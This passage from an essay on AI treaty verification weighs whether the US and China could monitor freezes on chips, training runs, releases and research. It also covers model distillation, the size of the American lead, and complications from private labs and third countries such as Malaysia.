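The most direct objection to any AI treaty comes from the R Street Institute, an American free-market think tank. Its paper *AI Dialogue with China* argues that "there is no equivalent of naval tonnage in the AI domain." Counting a model's parameters reveals little about its ability, and a research programme that obeys a treaty looks the same as one that breaks it. Dodge and Hochberg add that one model can write a legal brief in the morning and plan a phishing campaign at noon, with no change in inventory for an inspector to find. They conclude that neither inspections nor ceilings can work for computing time, models, engineers or electricity.

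That is too sweeping for computing time, which depends on physical chips from a small number of factories. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all of the most advanced chipmaking machines, and in 2026 Huawei could put Chinese-made memory in only about 16 per cent of its AI chips. Controls on this trade have worked where governments enforced them. After Washington threatened to restrict shipments to Malaysia, Malaysia began requiring export permits, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 per cent. Smugglers still get some chips through, and one network moved, or tried to move, at least $160 million worth. Even so, a freeze on new chips would be the easiest version to monitor, though everyone could keep using the chips they have.

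Training runs are harder. Epoch estimates how many operations some developers used to train their models, though it calls its figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative. The table converts these estimates into numbers of Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT chips, each of which performs about 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second. It assumes a 100-day run, chips working at a third of full speed, and 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including cooling.

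| Model | Index score | Training operations | Chips needed | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking (China) | 145.1 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | about 1,500 | 2 MW |
| GPT-5 (US) | 150.0 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | about 23,000 | 34 MW |
| Grok 4 (US) | 147.4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | about 174,000 | 260 MW |

A training run the size of Grok 4's would need as much electricity as a small city, so a government would struggle to hide it, but one the size of Kimi's would fit in an ordinary data centre. R Street is right that no simple count measures capability. Grok 4 used about 120 times as much computing as Kimi but scored only 2.4 points more, and GPT-5 used about an eighth as much computing as Grok 4 and beat it.

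A crude count can still support an agreement, since negotiators found throw-weight worth limiting even though it left out accuracy. The more serious problem is that a ceiling on computing would not stop AI models from improving. DeepSeek's R1 scored 139.3 in January 2025, and Kimi K2 Thinking reached 145.1 in November with nearly the same estimated amount of computing. Chan describes some of the techniques behind such gains, such as activating only part of a model for each word. The 1972 launcher freeze had the same weakness, since Soviet engineers put better missiles in the old silos.

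A ban on releases would be easy to observe, because a company cannot secretly sell a model to millions of people. China already requires models to pass a government review before release, so it has the means to enforce one. But a release ban would still let labs build stronger models for their own use, just as a ban only on deploying missiles would have let each side stockpile them. Research would be the hardest to monitor, because an outsider cannot tell from a data center's power use whether its chips are serving customers or helping to design the next model. A limit on automated research would therefore need inspectors inside the companies.

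R Street's two historical cases illustrate different dangers. The Soviet Union secretly broke the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which had no inspections, and this is good evidence that AI limits would need them. Japan openly left the Washington naval treaty system in 1934, after other navies had spent years planning around the treaty limits. That system failed even though tonnage was easy enough to count. A government that agreed to freeze AI would therefore have to keep the engineers and chips to restart quickly, whether or not it could detect cheating.

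### Would China slow down too?

In 1967 the United States stopped adding missile launchers, and the Soviet Union went on building until it had more. But if an American AI company stopped, its Chinese rivals might slow down too, partly because they copy American models by distillation. Chinese labs also buy training materials a few months later at lower prices and use methods that American labs have already proved. ChinaTalk calls this drafting, after cyclists who save energy by riding behind the leader. The nearest Cold War parallel is in electronics. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* retells the historian Chris Miller's account of Soviet engineers who were ordered to copy an American microchip exactly. Miller thinks this order kept them in second place.

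ChinaTalk relies on an Institute for Progress estimate that starts from computing power. A 16-to-1 advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling is worth 3.25 months:

lead in months = 3.25 × log₂(American compute ÷ Chinese compute)

The institute estimates that copying recovers about 6.5 of the 13 months, which is roughly the lag that Epoch observes. This has the same effect as giving China four times as many chips. The table applies the formula to an American slowdown that limits how much computing the labs may use. Nobody knows whether copying saves a fixed number of months or a share of the lead, so the table shows both cases.

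| American compute in use | Lead before copying | Copying worth 6.5 months | Copying worth half the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| Half | 9.75 months | 3.25 months | 4.9 months |
| A quarter | 6.5 months | none | 3.25 months |

American labs could thus give up half their computing and stay ahead on either assumption, which supports ChinaTalk's view that slowing down has smaller drawbacks than people expect. A complete halt is riskier. Chinese labs could roughly match existing American models by copying them, but could not surpass them that way. Without copying, they would need about 13 months to reach the same level. A six-month halt would probably leave the United States level or slightly ahead, but a two-year halt, the upper end of what Amodei hopes to gain, would leave it behind.

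The calculation depends on how much copying helps, and the evidence is mixed. DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its most powerful model, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. This shows that the technique can improve a small model, but not that it keeps a whole industry near the frontier. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), a post on a technical blog, accepts that copied data give reasoning models a good start but denies that they are the main source of Chinese progress. Chan agrees that copying does not fully explain that progress, and points to original Chinese research that American scientists recognize. ChinaTalk answers that Chinese innovations also spread to American labs, and that there are far more American ones.

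ByteDance provides a rough test of the institute's estimate. In July its founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff that the company would not copy other firms' models, because copying would let it catch up with the leaders but hardly ever pass them. He acknowledged that ByteDance was falling behind as a result. If its models slip by about six months while its Chinese rivals keep pace, the estimate will look sound.

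A second test began in the autumn, when Anthropic said that new defences had cut the data that copiers collect by 90 to 99 per cent. If copying matters as much as the institute thinks, the gap should widen over the following months. The late-November estimate of up to nine months is consistent with a widening gap. But the American rules on rented chips tightened at the same time, and Zhipu reportedly delayed its releases for lack of chips, so nobody can yet separate the two causes. Chinese labs can still learn from American coding tools, because the tools' actions remain visible when the model's reasoning is hidden. Alibaba's campaign of 151 million exchanges with Anthropic's models targeted this kind of work.

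These defences also weaken the case for slowing down alone. If American companies succeed in cutting off their rivals, the Chinese labs will fall further behind at first, but a later American slowdown will no longer hold them back. For this reason, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, separate the abilities China has built at home from those it takes from the United States. They argue that the gap that matters for pacing is the one that would exist if the United States slowed down. mtslive's *America First* finds it plausible that slowing American labs would slow everyone, but admits that this is speculation. It suggests measuring how much of each new foreign model derives from American ones, a figure nobody yet publishes.

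### Companies and other countries

In 1982 two governments owned every weapon that Forsberg's freeze would have covered. Private companies build frontier AI, so a freeze would also lock in their positions against one another. A freeze that began on 18 November 2025 would have left Google in first place, six days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 and 23 days before OpenAI released GPT-5.2. Both models must have been close to finished by then. Anthropic and OpenAI would have had grounds to charge that the freeze locked in their disadvantage, even if the treaty suited the US government.

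Britain and France complicated the missile talks, but a freeze on AI would need many more countries. Tencent rents chips from the American company Oracle, ByteDance runs a cluster in Norway, and most of the computing power that Chinese firms rent is in Southeast Asia. In 2025 four Chinese engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, planning to train a model on some 300 rented servers and fly home with it. If a treaty bound only Washington and Beijing, the two governments would have to stop Chinese companies from doing this or persuade Malaysia to stop them. China's new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization has 29 founding members, including Russia and Indonesia, but not the United States, Britain or the European Union, so it could not settle a freeze treaty on its own. A company that has published a model's weights cannot take them back, so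 anyone with enough chips, in any country, could go on improving the model after the freeze began.
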